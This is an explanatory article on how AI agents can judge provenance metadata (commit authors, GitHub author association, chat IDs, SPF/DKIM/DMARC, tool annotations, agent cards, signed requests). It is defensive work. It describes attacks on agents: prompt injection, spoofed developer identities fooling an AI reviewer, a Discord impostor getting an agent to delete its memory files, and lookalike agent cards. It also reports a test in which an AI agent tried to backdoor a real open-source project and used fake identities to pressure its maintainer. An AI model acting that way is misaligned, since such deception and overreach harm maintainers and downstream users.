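# Platform-attested and self-asserted metadata: what an AI agent can trust about where text comes from

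## What is the difference between metadata a platform sets and metadata a sender claims?

Metadata is information about a message, file or action rather than its content, such as the author's name and role, the time, or a signature. An email has a sender line, a comment on a website appears under an account name, and a photograph may carry a record of its edits. Readers use these labels to work out provenance, which means where content came from and who handled it. The labels matter a lot for an AI agent because it may act on what it reads before any person has looked at it. A server or signer that the sender does not control sets some of these labels, and the sender writes the others.

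An agent is a language model joined to software that lets it do more than produce text. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes how the model emits a call to a tool, and the surrounding system, which holds the credentials, executes the call and can feed the result into the model's next run. A tool might search the web, run a command or send a message. The surrounding software, which engineers call the harness, also assembles everything the model reads, and at this step the labels showing where text came from start to become unclear.

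### How the harness builds one stream of text

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. When a user types a request, the harness appends it to a prompt that already contains standing instructions, a list of tools and a short description of the agent's working folder. Software converts the prompt into tokens, whole numbers that stand for pieces of text, and the model continues the sequence by either answering the user or calling a tool. If it calls a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram in a project's README file, the model calls a tool to read the file, and the harness appends the file's text to the same prompt. An agent could repeat this loop hundreds of times before it answers, and the prompt for the user's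 next request includes the earlier conversation.

The model reads text by the company that built it, by its user and by whoever last edited a README, all in one sequence. The harness adds role markers to indicate whether text comes from the system, the user or a tool. But each marker covers a whole item, so the marker on a tool's output shows that the text came through a tool without identifying who wrote the text the tool fetched.

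A web page shows the account name in a fixed place above the comment, where the commenter normally can't write, so a reader can tell the two apart. A model receives both as text in a prompt. If the harness writes the author's name on one line, and the commenter has typed a different name and a title on the next, the two lines look much alike. The model has to infer which line the harness added and which is part of the comment.

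The best-known danger of this design is prompt injection, in which someone puts text in material an agent reads to make the agent follow them instead of its user. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may treat that sentence as an instruction rather than as data. Databases have a similar weakness, since text from a web form can run as a database command, but programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, and David C thinks there may never be a comparable fix.

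A false label is less conspicuous than an injected command. The CV might contain no commands but falsely say that the candidate has already passed a first interview. A model that ignored every instruction in every CV could still believe this and give the same score as if it had obeyed an injected command. Teaching a model to disregard commands in data therefore leaves much of the problem unsolved.

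### One test: who can write this field?

Platform-attested and self-asserted metadata differ in who can write the field. A server or signer other than the sender writes platform-attested metadata, and the sender cannot set it at will. The sender chooses self-asserted metadata freely, and nobody checks it.

How official a field looks doesn't show whether the platform or the sender set it. MITRE's *CWE-807*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of a website that reads a visitor's role from a cookie, a small piece of data that the visitor's own browser stores. The programmer assumes that nobody will change the cookie. Most visitors never see it, but any of them can edit it, so the role it contains is only the visitor's claim. The catalogue lists real products that gave administrator rights to anyone who set a cookie called "admin" to 1. MITRE's first remedy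 is to keep such information on the server.

The test also doesn't separate true labels from false ones, since most people who type a name type their own. A self-asserted label is still weak evidence, because a dishonest sender can produce it as easily as an honest one.

A user chooses how an account name is spelled, but the platform attests that the name belongs on a post. At registration, the user may pick a name that resembles somebody else's. From then on, the server sets which account name appears on each post, and the user cannot post under another account's name without getting into that account.

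### Hashes, signatures, certificates and trust lists

A server can attest a value by keeping it in its own database and showing it to whoever asks, which works as long as the reader gets the value from the server. Once a file is shared separately from the server, its label has to go with it. The label then needs a binding, which ties it to one particular content, person, time and action so that nobody can move it to another.

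The simplest ingredient is a hash, a short string that a program computes from a piece of content. The same content always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a very different one, and with a sound method nobody can in practice find a second file with the same hash. A hash can therefore identify one exact version of a file. It doesn't show who made the file, because anyone can compute a hash, and someone who replaces the file can also replace the hash listed beside it. For data that must be stored on the user's machine, MITRE recommends a keyed hash. The server computes it using a secret that only the server has, so the user can't compute a valid hash for an altered value.

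A digital signature does this job for readers who share no secret with the signer. Only the signer's private key can produce the signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, which the signer publishes. According to the *Glossary* of digital identity terms from NIST, the US standards institute, a signature protects authenticity (the data came from its purported source) and integrity (nobody has altered it). It does not keep the data secret or protect against replay, in which somebody resends a genuine signed message. If a signed note contains only the word "approved", anyone with a copy can attach it to a different document next month, and the signature will still be valid. The signer should sign the document's hash and the date as well.

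A valid signature proves that the holder of some key signed, but not who that holder is. A certificate links the key to an identity. It is a document, signed by a certificate authority (an organisation that vouches for keys), that ties a public key to an identifier such as a company's name. The reader then has to trust the authority's key. Another authority may vouch for that key, but the chain must end at a trust list, which contains the keys or authorities that the reader's software accepts without further proof. NIST calls such a key a trust anchor. Software trusts it because somebody built it in or delivered it by a separate secure route, not because a third party vouches for it.

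Somebody therefore decides what goes on the trust list, and how far each signature can be trusted depends on that decision. Anyone can generate a pair of keys and sign a file under the name "the maintainer", and the signature will be mathematically valid. But without a certificate that leads to the trust list, the name is as self-asserted as one typed at the bottom of an email.

### Authentication, authorization and truth

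Authentication is meant to establish who someone is. In NIST's definition, a person proves control of something tied to an account, such as a password or a hardware key. Strictly, this shows only that somebody controls the account, so a thief with the password would pass. Authorization is the decision to grant access, and it determines what the person may decide. Software usually bases it on attributes of the account, such as its role. Neither authentication nor authorization establishes whether a statement is true.

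*Verifiable Credentials Overview* (Bernstein, Burnett and colleagues, 2025) uses a university degree to explain a web standard for signed credentials. A university issues a signed statement that a person named Pat is a graduate. Pat holds it, perhaps in a digital wallet, and presents it to an employer, whose software verifies it. The check proves who issued the credential and that nobody has tampered with it. The standard itself, W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), states that passing the check does not imply that the claims are true. For example, a clerk at the university may have entered the wrong name. Even if the claims are true, the employer still decides whether to hire Pat.

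Labels that identify a sender matter more for messages that grant permission than for factual claims the agent can check. If a stranger reports a bug in a program, the agent can run the program and see, so the stranger's identity hardly matters. If the same stranger writes that the agent may delete the backups, the agent has no comparable test to run. A permission exists only if somebody entitled to give it gave it, so the agent has to know who is speaking and what that person may decide.

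### Four questions and one pull request

An agent can assess most labels by asking who set the label, what its binding covers, exactly what it states, and whether that bears on the decision at hand. A label can do well on the first three questions and still be useless because what it states is irrelevant to the decision.

Suppose an agent looks after a project on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and work on it together. Someone opens a pull request, which is a proposal to change the project's code, and its description says "approved by the maintainer", meaning the person who runs the project. The agent must decide whether the maintainer really approved the change. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) describes automated reviewers of this kind, whose prompts can include the text of a pull request word for word. The paper draws the trust boundary with the operator's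 own instructions on one side and titles, descriptions and submitted code on the other.

In GitHub's API documentation, *REST API endpoints for pull requests* lists a title and a description that the submitter writes as free text. GitHub's server adds the account's login, its author association (how the account relates to the project, such as OWNER) and, if the change is merged into the project, the time of the merge. GitHub records approvals separately, as *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews* describes.

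| Label | Who set it? | What does its binding cover? | What does it state? | Does it show that a maintainer approved this code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Approved by the maintainer" in the description | The submitter | No reviewer, time or version of the code | That somebody approved something | No |
| Author name on the commit (a saved version of the code) | Whoever made the commit | That one commit | A name | No |
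| Account login | GitHub | This pull request | Which account opened it | No |
| Author association | GitHub | The account and this project | The account's standing | No |
| Merge time | GitHub | This pull request | When the change went in, if it did | No |
| Review with the state "approved" | GitHub, on the reviewer's action | The reviewer's account, a time and one commit | That this account approved that commit | Yes, if the reviewer is a maintainer and the commit is the current one |

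The author name on the commit comes from the settings of Git, the program that records versions of code. GitHub's *Setting your username in Git* says that users can enter any text there. Git then binds the name tightly to the commit by computing the commit's hash from the author name along with the code, so nobody can change the name later without changing the hash. But nobody checked whether the name was true when it was entered.

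The platform attests the login and the author association, but they describe the person who opened the pull request, and the agent needs to know whether somebody else approved it. They can still help the agent judge the description. If the login is the maintainer's own account, the claim of approval is the maintainer's statement, and the agent has some reason to accept it. If the account belongs to a newcomer, the same claim is hearsay. The merge time doesn't show whether anyone approved the change. It is normally empty while an approved change waits to be merged, and a filled one shows that the code was merged but not that anybody read it.

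A GitHub reviewer picks a verdict (approve, request changes or comment) separately from writing any text, so a remark containing the word "approved" does not turn a comment into an approval. In the review record, GitHub's server also stores the hash of the commit under review, which the agent can compare with the hash of the latest commit in the pull request. If the submitter has added code since the review, the hashes differ and the approval covers only the older version. The agent must still check that the reviewer's account is authorized to approve.

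If there is no such record, the agent has found no evidence of approval beyond the submitter's word. It should not conclude that the submitter lied, since the maintainer may have agreed by phone, but it can ask the maintainer.

### Attested by whom, and how firmly?

Asking who can write a field gives a clear answer for a cookie or a typed name. For other fields the answer is a matter of degree, because forging them could take anything from an afternoon's work to breaking modern cryptography. MITRE's entry describes a case in between. Some servers decide whether to trust an incoming connection by looking up the name of the machine it comes from, and an attacker can corrupt the lookup. The numerical network address is more reliable. Attackers can forge it too, but they then have trouble seeing the replies. MITRE allows the address as one part of a check but advises against relying on it alone.

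*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents' actions get recorded, separates how a record came about from how well it resists later changes. The word "attested" tends to blur this distinction. The harness may have emitted the record as the event happened, a person or a model may have inferred it afterwards, or the agent may have declared it about itself, which the survey ranks weakest. A plain log that the harness wrote at the time can have an impeccable origin but no protection against later changes. The descriptions of recording systems that the survey reviews do not report signatures or tamper-evidence, so a reader of such a log has to trust whoever holds it.

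Every attested value depends on its attester. GitHub's fields are good evidence for a reader who trusts GitHub to run its servers properly and keep its users' accounts secure. An agent also depends on its harness, which fetches the value and passes it on. A value loses its attested status when someone copies it. If the harness queries GitHub about an account and the reply contains OWNER, GitHub has attested that value, but if somebody pastes the same reply into a chat message, the agent has only that person's word for it.

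## Which author and sender fields can an agent believe on GitHub, chat and email?

GitHub shows a name, a picture and often a profile link beside a commit, and an agent can also get the account's login from GitHub's API. GitHub derives most of this from an email address that whoever made the commit typed in, so a stranger can make somebody else's account appear there, even though the information looks platform-attested. Chat and email have similarly misleading fields, but they usually have a better one nearby that the agent could use instead.

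### The author of a commit

*Attributing Open-Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult* (Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues, NDSS 2025) traces how a change reaches GitHub. The author edits the files, the committer bundles the edits into a commit, and the pusher uploads the commit to the server. The author and committer are usually the same person, but the Linux kernel project, for example, handles changes by email and lets only a few people commit them. Git fills in the names and email addresses of the author and committer from its free-text settings. Only the pusher has to log in, but GitHub shows the author's name beside the commit.

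The pusher also needs permission to write to the repository, but this offers limited protection because anyone can fork (copy) a public project, push commits to the fork and open a pull request on the original.

GitHub looks up the author's email address in a commit and, if an account has registered it, links the author's name to that account's profile. *GitHub Commit Autopsy*, a guide to which commit data GitHub checks, describes a real commit that somebody else made under the name and email address of Guillermo Rauch, chief executive of the software company Vercel. GitHub's API returns two author entries for this commit. One has the name, address and date as typed, and the other has Rauch's login and account number, which GitHub found by looking up the address.

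Discarding the typed entry and giving the model only the login would make things worse, because the model would have no hint that the identity began as free text. GitHub writes the login but computes it from what the sender typed, so it isn't enough to ask who can write a field.

The commit supposedly by Rauch also opened at a web address belonging to actions/checkout, a component that GitHub publishes and many projects use, although nobody had merged it into that project. GitHub shares storage between a project and its forks, so a commit that exists only in a fork can open under the original project's address. The hash correctly identified the commit but couldn't show that the project had accepted it. To confirm that, an agent has to check whether the commit is on one of the project's own branches. The date doesn't help either, because it comes from the committer's machine, where it can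 be set to any day.

Holtgrave and colleagues studied about 50,000 open-source projects on which much other software depends, covering some 26 million commits. They found that an outsider could abuse the contribution process in 85.9% of the projects. They also found 573,043 email addresses in existing commits that a malicious person could claim, which would give their account credit for work they didn't do. An attacker can also borrow an author name to make new code look like the work of a known developer. These figures don't count actual attacks. Most of the 55 pieces of online security advice that the study reviewed warned about borrowed names, but none mentioned email addresses that no account had registered.

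The author field can mislead even when everyone is honest. *The Attribution Problem* (kody-w, 2026) describes a pull request with 338 lines of code written by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent ran on kody-w's machine and used the Git settings there, so every commit listed kody-w as its author, which would mislead a reader who wanted to know who wrote the code. The pull request's description correctly disclosed that Claude Code had generated the code, but it was also self-asserted free text.

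### The "Verified" mark

A committer can sign a commit with a private key. GitHub displays a "Verified" mark if the signature is valid and the key belongs to an account that has confirmed the committer's email address. The mark is much better evidence than a typed name, because a stranger who knows only the name and address can't produce it. GitHub uses its own key to sign commits that people make on its website, and the mark on those commits shows only that somebody had logged in to the account.

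*GitHub Commit Autopsy* lists what GitHub's "Verified" mark doesn't establish, such as whether the signing key has been stolen and whether it belongs to the right person. A project that needs more certainty can keep its own list of trusted developers' keys and check signatures against it.

The mark also applies to the committer, who may not be the author. GitHub has an optional setting, vigilant mode, that flags a user's unsigned commits as "Unverified". If the committer's signature is valid but the commit names a different author, GitHub marks it "Partially verified" when that author has turned on vigilant mode. Otherwise, GitHub can still mark it "Verified", even though the author signed nothing. An agent should compare the two names before treating the signature as the author's.

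An agent should not treat a missing signature as a warning sign. In the projects that Holtgrave and colleagues studied, 95.4% of users had never signed a commit and only 2.0% had signed all of theirs. Signing is becoming more common, but an agent that rejected every unsigned commit would still have rejected about half of the commits from 2023.

### A code reviewer and a famous name

In April 2026 Manifold Security tested an AI code reviewer that used Anthropic's model Claude and relied on the author field. Manifold configured the workflow to automatically approve requests from "recognized industry legends", and put a trusted developer's name and email address on a malicious change. The reviewer approved the change without independently verifying the code, according to SC Media's *AI code reviewer fooled by spoofed developer identity*, which summarises reporting by The Register.

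Under that rule, the reviewer had to accept a recognized name in place of inspecting the code, so the test doesn't show that Claude would have approved the same change if someone had simply asked for a review. But the reviewer did take the developer's identity from a field that anyone could fill in. SC Media also reports Manifold's view that spoofed credentials can fool AI models consistently, while a human reviewer might question an unusual change. One test of one workflow is weak evidence for that, and a person told to approve changes from famous developers might have done no better.

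The fault is in the workflow, since Git worked as designed, and the simplest fix is to delete the rule. A project that wants to treat known developers differently could check which account opened the pull request, but its reviewer should still read the code.

### Account logins and author association

Unlike the login on a commit, the login on a pull request or comment comes from GitHub's record of who was logged in. This proves that somebody with access to the account posted the text. But users can rename their accounts, and GitHub then lets someone else register the old login. A list of trusted logins can therefore come to include a stranger's account. The account number in GitHub's API stays the same, so a harness should store that.

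GitHub also attaches an author association, for which its documentation defines eight values.

| Value | What it means | Does it show that the account can change the code? |
|---|---|---|
| OWNER | The account owns the repository | Yes |
| MEMBER | The account belongs to the organisation that owns the repository | No, some members may only read |
| COLLABORATOR | Someone has invited the account to collaborate on the repository | No, the invitation may cover only reading |
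| CONTRIBUTOR | The account has committed to the repository before | No |
| FIRST_TIME_CONTRIBUTOR | The account has not committed to this repository before | No |
| FIRST_TIMER | The account has not committed to anything on GitHub before | No |
| MANNEQUIN | A placeholder for a user who has not claimed the identity | No |
| NONE | The account has no association with the repository | No |

COLLABORATOR implies write access only when a person owns the repository, because GitHub lets every collaborator on a personal repository change the code. If an organisation owns the repository, it chooses a role for each collaborator, and the lowest role allows only reading. An agent that sees COLLABORATOR on an organisation's repository therefore knows that someone invited the account, but not what access the account has.

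A single accepted commit, even a typo fix, is enough to earn the value CONTRIBUTOR. It carries no permissions, although the word suggests a position on the team. A former maintainer who has lost access may have the same value. MANNEQUIN appears when a project moves to GitHub from another system and GitHub has no account to match an old author. The author's name then comes from the imported records, so it is only as reliable as they were.

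To find out whether someone is allowed to order a change, an agent can query GitHub's API for that account's permission on the repository, such as read, write or admin. Author association is a rougher guide but better than no check, and some harnesses use it to filter which comments an agent reads. StepSecurity, a company that protects automated software builds, describes a public project in which any GitHub user could start a job by commenting on a pull request, because the job never checked the commenter's association. An attacker used this to run their own script, though the job later failed when it tried to upload changes.

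### Display names and user IDs in chat

Chat platforms usually give an account both a display name and a permanent ID. Discord assigns each new account a long number that never changes. Users choose their own display names, and two accounts can have the same one. People rarely see the number, so an owner who tells an agent to take orders only from Sam has probably given it a display name, which is the less reliable identifier.

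Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested this in one of the eleven case studies in *Agents of Chaos*. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to break a group of agents that ran continuously on separate virtual machines and talked to people mainly through Discord. Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and held administrative control. Anyone else was a non-owner, even if the agent would talk to them.

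In the eighth case study, a non-owner changed their Discord display name to match the owner's. When the impostor wrote in the channel they had already been using, the agent noticed that the new name didn't fit the unchanged user ID. The impostor then opened a new private channel with the agent under the same false name. There was no earlier conversation in that channel to contradict it, and the agent accepted the impostor as its owner. It then carried out orders that only the owner should have been able to give, including deleting the files that held its memory and instructions.

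The user ID was as good evidence in the private channel as in the shared one, but the conversation around it had changed. The agent had caught the first attempt by noticing an inconsistency. In the private channel, the sender was consistent from the first message, so to catch the second attempt the agent needed to compare the sender's ID with a stored ID for the owner.

Shapira and colleagues write that "displayed identity should not be conflated with verified authority." In practice, this means recording the owner's ID when the agent is set up and checking it for every privileged request, in every channel. The agents in the study could edit any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions, so anyone who could talk an agent into it could have changed an ID stored there. The ID would be safer in the harness, which could block a deletion regardless of how the model identified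 the requester.

The study was exploratory. It notes that a single counterexample can be enough to demonstrate a vulnerability, but it doesn't show how often agents fall for a changed name. The agents also had no restrictions on their tools, which made the mistake more damaging than it would be for an agent that can only answer questions.

A user ID shows only that a message came from the same account as before. A thief who takes over the owner's account has the same ID. The ID also doesn't show that the account ever belonged to the owner, so somebody has to establish that separately at the start. Some messages don't come from a user account at all. Discord lets outside software post to a channel through a webhook, a private web address, and anyone who has the address can choose the name that appears on each message. If a harness passes the model only names, such a post will look to the model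 like one from a person.

### The From line in email

The agents in *Agents of Chaos* also had email accounts, where they answered routine messages and were meant to refer suspicious ones to their owners. Senders have even more freedom in email. Their software writes the From line that the recipient sees, usually a display name followed by an address. Mail servers use a separate envelope address to deliver the message and to return it if delivery fails. The basic mail protocol doesn't require either address to be genuine, or the two to match. Mail providers have added three checks to compensate.

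With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of a domain, the part of an address after the @ sign, publishes a list of servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks the sending server against the list for the domain in the envelope address, so a pass doesn't verify the From line.

With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), a server digitally signs the body and selected header lines of an email on behalf of a domain, which publishes the matching public key. A valid signature shows that this domain signed the message and that nobody has since altered the signed parts. However, the domain may differ from the one in the From line, and someone can resend a signed message to new recipients.

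DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) connects these checks to the address the reader sees. A message passes if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the one in the From line. The domain's owner also publishes a policy asking receivers to deliver failing messages as usual, treat them as suspicious or reject them.

Of the three, an agent should look at the DMARC result first, but DMARC authenticates a domain, not a person. Suppose an agent pays invoices from a supplier called Northgate, whose domain is northgate.example. A message arrives from "Maria Keller, Northgate" at northgate-billing.example, a domain that a fraudster registered that morning. The message can pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC because the fraudster controls the domain and can set up all three. Those results show that the message came from northgate-billing.example, but not that the domain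 has any connection to Northgate, and none of the checks covers the name Maria Keller. The agent needs a stored record of the supplier's real domain, just as the Discord agent needed its owner's ID.

Even if an email passes authentication for the right domain, someone other than the named sender may have written it. Northgate's mail server may let one employee send under another's address, and an intruder in Keller's mailbox can send mail that passes every check. That risk may be acceptable for a question about delivery dates, but the agent should confirm a request to change the bank account through a phone number or contact it already had.

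A failed check is also ambiguous, because legitimate mail can fail. If a colleague forwards a message automatically, the forwarding server may not be on the original domain's SPF list, and a mailing list that adds a footer can break a DKIM signature. This is one reason some domain owners ask receivers to deliver mail that fails.

The receiving server normally writes the results into a header line called Authentication-Results. A sender can add a line with that name before sending the message, claiming that all three checks passed. The harness should therefore accept only the line that its own mail server wrote, and give the model the result separately from the message.

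### Stars, forks and a long history

An agent that doesn't know an author may fall back on reputation. GitHub shows how many accounts have starred (bookmarked) a repository and how many have forked it. The server keeps these counts, so users can't simply enter larger ones, but one operator can inflate them by running many accounts. A commit history is weaker evidence still, because Git takes the authors and dates from whoever makes the commits, so a week-old project can have a log that shows five years of activity.

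Neely (2026), in *Manufactured credibility meets AI-assisted discovery*, summarises an investigation that the security company Island published on 13 October 2026. Attackers had given 88 GitHub repositories fake stars, forks and commit histories. The repositories contained working software, but installing it also installed, through a chain of other packages, a program that gave the attackers remote control of the machine. Island's researchers picked one of the 88, an unofficial add-on for the shopping platform Shopify, and, in a new ChatGPT session without logging in, asked for the best options. ChatGPT listed the malicious repository among its top recommendations, and Google's AI Overview mentioned it too.

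Island could not tell which signal had led ChatGPT to recommend the repository, so it does not claim that the fake stars did. It also did not know whether the attackers had been trying to influence AI systems. The repository did what it advertised, so a model might have recommended it for its description alone. To separate these explanations, someone would have to vary the stars and history while keeping the software and its description fixed.

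In July, Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) had described a much larger campaign of about 7,600 malicious repositories, more than 800 of which posed as add-ons for AI agents. Public catalogues listed the fake add-ons more than 600 times, which gave them a second apparent endorsement. When Island's researchers had Claude Code search for a tool, in one run it recommended a harmless repository but offered a malicious one as a legitimate alternative. In other runs it detected the malicious content and left the repository out. Those successes depended on the repository's contents, which are more useful evidence than popularity about whether code is safe to install.

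### Two accounts and one agent

GitHub's server can attest that two comments came from different accounts, and readers tend to infer that two people agree. In July 2026, an AI agent exploited this inference during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the agent, running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, was given a simulated cybersecurity challenge and looked for a way to solve it on the real internet. It tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to approve the code.

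The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) adds that one of these identities posed as a user of the software who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. Both accounts existed, and GitHub correctly showed which one wrote each comment. But the claim to be an independent reviewer was false, and GitHub doesn't check such claims. A bystander publicly warned that the code was malicious, and the maintainer refused to approve it.

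AISI had turned on internet access and turned off the developers' cyber-misuse filters, and it says these choices partly enabled the behaviour. It ran the challenge 122 times across seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, mostly in one connected line of activity, so the count is a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere. AISI also could not say for certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic nevertheless called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment that October.

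AISI and GitHub removed what the agent had left behind and notified the users the agent had contacted. AISI is adding tighter network controls and live monitoring to its tests. These measures restrain the agent under test, but maintainers still have no field that shows whether two accounts belong to the same operator.

Several actors can also share one account. One of AISI's agents left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them, so several agents used the same login. In kody-w's commits, a person and a programming agent shared one name. An account is a unit of access that one or more people or programs may use, and one operator may hold several accounts.

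A project is safer if its decisions don't depend on how many accounts support a change. When a project requires an approving review before a merge, GitHub counts only reviews from accounts with write access, no matter how many other accounts approve. An AI reviewer should treat praise from unknown accounts the same way. It learns very little from a comment that only says somebody else has checked the code.

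| Field | Who sets it? | What does it prove? | What does it not prove? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit author name, email and date | Whoever makes the commit | What that person entered | Who wrote the code, or when |
| Profile link and login on a commit | GitHub, from the typed email | That an account has registered that address | That the account's holder made the commit |
| "Verified" mark | GitHub, after checking a signature | That a key GitHub accepts for the committer signed the commit | That the named author signed it, or that the code is safe |
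| Login and account number on a pull request or comment | GitHub | Which account posted it | Who was using the account |
| Author association | GitHub | How the account relates to the repository | Write access, except for OWNER |
| Chat display name | The user | What name the user chose | Which account or person is writing |
| Chat user ID | The chat platform | That the message came from the same account as before | That the account belongs to the owner |
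| Email From line | The sender | What the sender entered | Who sent the message |
| SPF pass | The receiving server | That the envelope domain permits the sending server | That the From line is genuine |
| DKIM pass | The receiving server | That a domain signed this text | That the domain matches the From line |
| DMARC pass | The receiving server | That SPF or DKIM supports the domain in the From line | Which person wrote, or that the domain is the one the reader has in mind |
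| Stars and forks | GitHub, from users' clicks | How many accounts starred or copied the project | How many people did, or that the code is safe |
| Length of commit history | Whoever makes the commits | What the log contains | How old or active the project is |
| Endorsement from a second account | Whoever controls that account | That a second account posted it | That a second person agrees |

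## What does a signature on a tool's output or an agent's identity prove?

A developer describes what a tool does, and a company lists the skills of an agent it offers to others. Both descriptions are self-asserted. A signature can show who wrote a description, but not whether it is accurate.

### What a tool's developer declares

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common standard for connecting models to tools. A server offers the tools, and the agent's harness connects to it as a client. The server can send annotations with each tool, including four yes-or-no hints about its behaviour: whether the tool only reads data, whether its changes can destroy anything, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it reaches outside systems.

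A harness might let a read-only tool run without asking the user, so a dishonest developer has a reason to label a tool that deletes files as read-only. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, such annotations "should be considered untrusted, unless obtained from a trusted server." Each client decides which servers to trust. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog reports that most clients trust any server the user has installed. These clients then trust a server the user found online as much as one run by the user's own company.

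False hints are dangerous when they make a tool look safer than it is. If a server sends no hints, the client is supposed to treat the tool as able to change and destroy data, so a developer gains little by declaring a harmless tool destructive. A harness can accept a warning from any server, but it should relax a check only when the hint comes from a server it has reason to trust.

The hints also describe the tool, not the text it returns. A calendar tool may be correctly marked read-only and still return an event description that a stranger wrote. GitHub and OpenAI have drafted further annotations for trust and sensitivity, but the Model Context Protocol group working on them still lists as an open question whether tool responses should have annotations at all.

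### Comparing what a tool declares with what it does

A trusted developer's hints can be wrong, and a tool can change after review. *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) proposes ContractGuard, which checks both a tool's declaration and its behaviour. ContractGuard protects a safety gate that hides a dangerous tool from the model until the task needs it and the user has authorized it. The gate relies on a declared contract that lists what each tool requires, what it does and what risks it carries. These contracts are similar to MCP's annotations but more detailed. An attacker who falsifies a contract can make the gate reveal the tool without having to influence the model.

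ContractGuard first checks that a trusted signer signed the contract. It then compares the important fields with a trusted reference copy, because even a trusted signer's contract may declare powers the tool should not have. After the tool runs, ContractGuard compares the result with the declared effects and discards anything undeclared before the gate can rely on it. For example, if a weather tool's result also marked a payment as approved, ContractGuard would drop the approval.

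Iyer and Suresh Babu tested this in a simulation with 100 tools, eight of them high-risk. They gave the attacker 256 ways of altering the contracts and behaviour for each high-risk tool. With only the first one or two checks, the attacker could expose seven of the eight high-risk tools. The gate could properly reveal the eighth anyway. With all three checks, no alteration worked. Tests with six commercially hosted models showed the same pattern, but they add only a little evidence because no model can call a tool it can't see.

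Lowering the tool's risk label alone exposed the tool in a quarter of cases, while falsifying its requirements and effects together exposed it every time. The gate selects the simplest way to complete the task, so it chooses a dangerous tool that is described as doing the whole job in one step.

All of this depends on the reference copy. If an attacker replaces it, ContractGuard will restore the attacker's values. The last check runs after the tool has acted, so it can't recall an email the tool has sent. Real tools are also harder to observe than simulated ones, because a tool can delete a file without the deletion appearing in its result. ContractGuard is a research proposal, and its perfect score isn't a reliable forecast of how it would perform with deployed tools.

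### Agent cards and their lookalikes

Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 to let agents find each other and hand over work. A provider publishes an agent card, a file that gives the agent's name, description, skills and the address for requests. Another agent may read the card and decide whether to use the service before any person has seen the card. Version 1.0 of the protocol lets providers sign their cards but doesn't require it (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026, *We Have All the Cards*).

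In *A2ASecBench*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could recognise a genuine card by reading it. They mixed one genuine card with ten lookalikes and counted the attack as successful unless the agent picked the genuine one. Averaged across models, the attack succeeded about 82% of the time in each of travel, healthcare and finance. Random picking would fail about 91% of the time, so the models did only slightly better than chance. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old. A newer model might spot more oddities, but it would still be comparing text that anyone can write. If the genuine card were signed and the harness had the right public key, the harness could identify the card by checking its signature.

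Li and colleagues call for a version of the protocol that cryptographically binds both identity and capabilities. Binding capabilities is much harder. In another test, they added an agent whose card listed only harmless functions while its software also contained hidden ones. The system never detected the mismatch, and its score on ordinary healthcare tasks fell from 0.872 to 0.595. The deceptive provider could have signed that card, and the signature would have been valid. Someone other than the provider would have to examine the agent and sign a statement about what it can do, and even then the provider could change the software afterward.

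Agent cards are still rare on the open web. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid cards, though their search would miss cards in private directories. Two reviewers classed 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card's provider had written in it that its agent should be the top recommendation in its field. The reviewers judged only the text, so a harmful agent with an ordinary description would have passed.

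The same paper proposes having a separate model screen each card. When the researchers planted manipulations in real cards, GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% of them and wrongly flagged one of 60 untouched cards. On invented cards, the nine models they tried caught between 25.8% and 92.3%. A harness has reason to use both screening and signatures, because screening can catch a suspicious description from a known publisher, while a signature can catch an impostor whose description looks innocent.

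### Signed requests on the web

Agents, browsers and other programs identify themselves to websites with a User-Agent string, a line that names the software. The sender can put anything there, so a scraper can call itself Googlebot, the name of Google's search crawler. Similarly, in the July version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP, 2026), each request now carries a client name and version that the client fills in itself.

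RFC 9421, an internet standard from 2024, defines a way to sign web requests and responses. The signer lists which parts the signature covers, such as the address and certain header lines. To cover the body, the signer can put a hash of it in a header line and sign that line. Anyone who handles the message can change any part the signer left out without breaking the signature, so the recipient needs to check the list as well as the signature.

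A set of drafts called Web Bot Auth applies this standard to automated visitors. A bot's operator publishes its public keys at a known web address and signs each request with a signature that is specific to the site being visited and has an expiry time. The site can look up the keys and confirm who operates the bot. It can't tell from the signature which user sent the bot or what the user wants.

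Companies began using these drafts before they became a standard. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was signing requests from ChatGPT's agent. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, was accepting these signatures as proof of who operates a bot, and Amazon supported them in its cloud browser for agents and its web firewall. Other bots still send only a User-Agent string, so a missing signature is weak evidence against a visitor, as it is against a commit on GitHub.

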